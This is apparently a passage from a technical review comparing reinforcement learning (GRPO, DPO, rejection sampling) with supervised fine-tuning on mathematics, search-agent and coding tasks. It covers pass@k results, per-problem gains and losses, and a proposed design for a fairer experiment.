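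On 1,060 new mathematics problems with a 32,000-token limit, two 1.5-billion-parameter models showed real crossings, but two 7-billion-parameter models did not. The losses came from a few problems. In 128 tries per problem, DeepScaleR never solved 33 problems that its base model had solved at least once, but it solved about 12 that the base model never had. On those 33, it mostly repeated one wrong answer. The effect on a given problem can be unpredictable. A base model solved each of two other problems 14 times in 128 tries, but after reinforcement learning its successor ProRL solved one 105 times and never solved the other.

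Yang then trained one base model with GRPO and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning, and tested the resulting models on 3,000 mathematics problems with up to 4,096 tries. GRPO raised pass@1 by about 23 points and fine-tuning by 12. But all four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 tries. With all 4,096, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while the fine-tuned model solved 24 more. Fine-tuning used reference solutions, which may have taught the model methods it rarely used, while GRPO trained only on the model's own attempts. The GRPO runs also lasted only 100 updates.

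Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, got the opposite result with search agents. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by fine-tuning on expert examples and another by GRPO, using the same 200 questions for both. Some test questions, such as those asking for the nationality of a film's director, required the result of one search to make the next. With 64 tries at each of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77, the fine-tuned model 73 and the GRPO model 81.

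The GRPO model gained five questions that the original model never solved and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not in the training data, the GRPO model gained three and lost three, so some movement in both directions is normal. There is stronger evidence of a difference between the two trained models. The GRPO model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and the fine-tuned model solved only one that the GRPO model missed. Under the same assumption, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time.

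Zhai and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning adds more when a task takes several dependent steps, because the model can learn to combine skills it already has. Repairing software is such a task, and in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* reinforcement learning raised pass@8 on the held-out issues from 51.1% to 60.7%. But eight tries are too few to show whether the fine-tuned model could have caught up with more tries. For code, most of the evidence still fits the simpler view that training makes rare solutions more common. In the game experiment by Zhou and colleagues, for instance, the starting model also solved the "new" tasks when it had 512 more tries.

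### What a fair comparison would need

The next table lists what the main comparisons kept the same.

| Study | Methods | Kept the same | Differed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miao and colleagues | rejection sampling, DPO | model, tasks, tests, passing programs | use of failures, link to a reference model |
| Yin and colleagues | fine-tuning, DPO, both | model, tasks, preferred programs | use of rejected programs, training time |
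| RLEF | fine-tuning on successes, PPO | model, tasks, tests | use of failures, fresh samples, compute |
| Zhai and colleagues | fine-tuning, GRPO | model, questions | source of the answers, compute |
| Yang | fine-tuning, GRPO | model, pool of problems | number of problems used, source of the answers |

A better experiment would give rejection sampling, DPO and GRPO the same starting model, 5,000 tasks and set of trusted tests. If GRPO goes through the tasks once and samples 16 programs for each, the model writes 80,000 programs. Rejection sampling and DPO could train on 80,000 programs from the original model. Each would also need a second version that works through ten batches of 500 tasks and samples new programs from the updated model before each batch. Comparing the two versions would show how much fresh samples help. Comparing batched rejection sampling with GRPO would show how much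 learning from failures helps, provided that both use the same penalty for drifting from the original model.

Methods that use the same number of programs can take different amounts of computing time, so the researchers should report both. They should also spend the same effort on choosing the learning rate for each method. Repeating the experiments with tests the model wrote itself would show which method is harmed most by wrong test results. Using both a base model and an instruction-tuned one would separate learning to program from learning how to answer.

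The evaluation would have to cover all three kinds of generalisation. It would need short functions, contest problems and repository repairs, some unrelated tasks to detect forgetting, and several hundred attempts at problems that the original model rarely solves. HumanEval+ alone would be too small. For a model that solves about 70% of its 164 problems, the standard error is 3.6 points, which is larger than many of the differences between methods in this section. With 1,500 problems it would be 1.2 points, and repeating each training run a few times would show how much of the remaining difference is due to chance.
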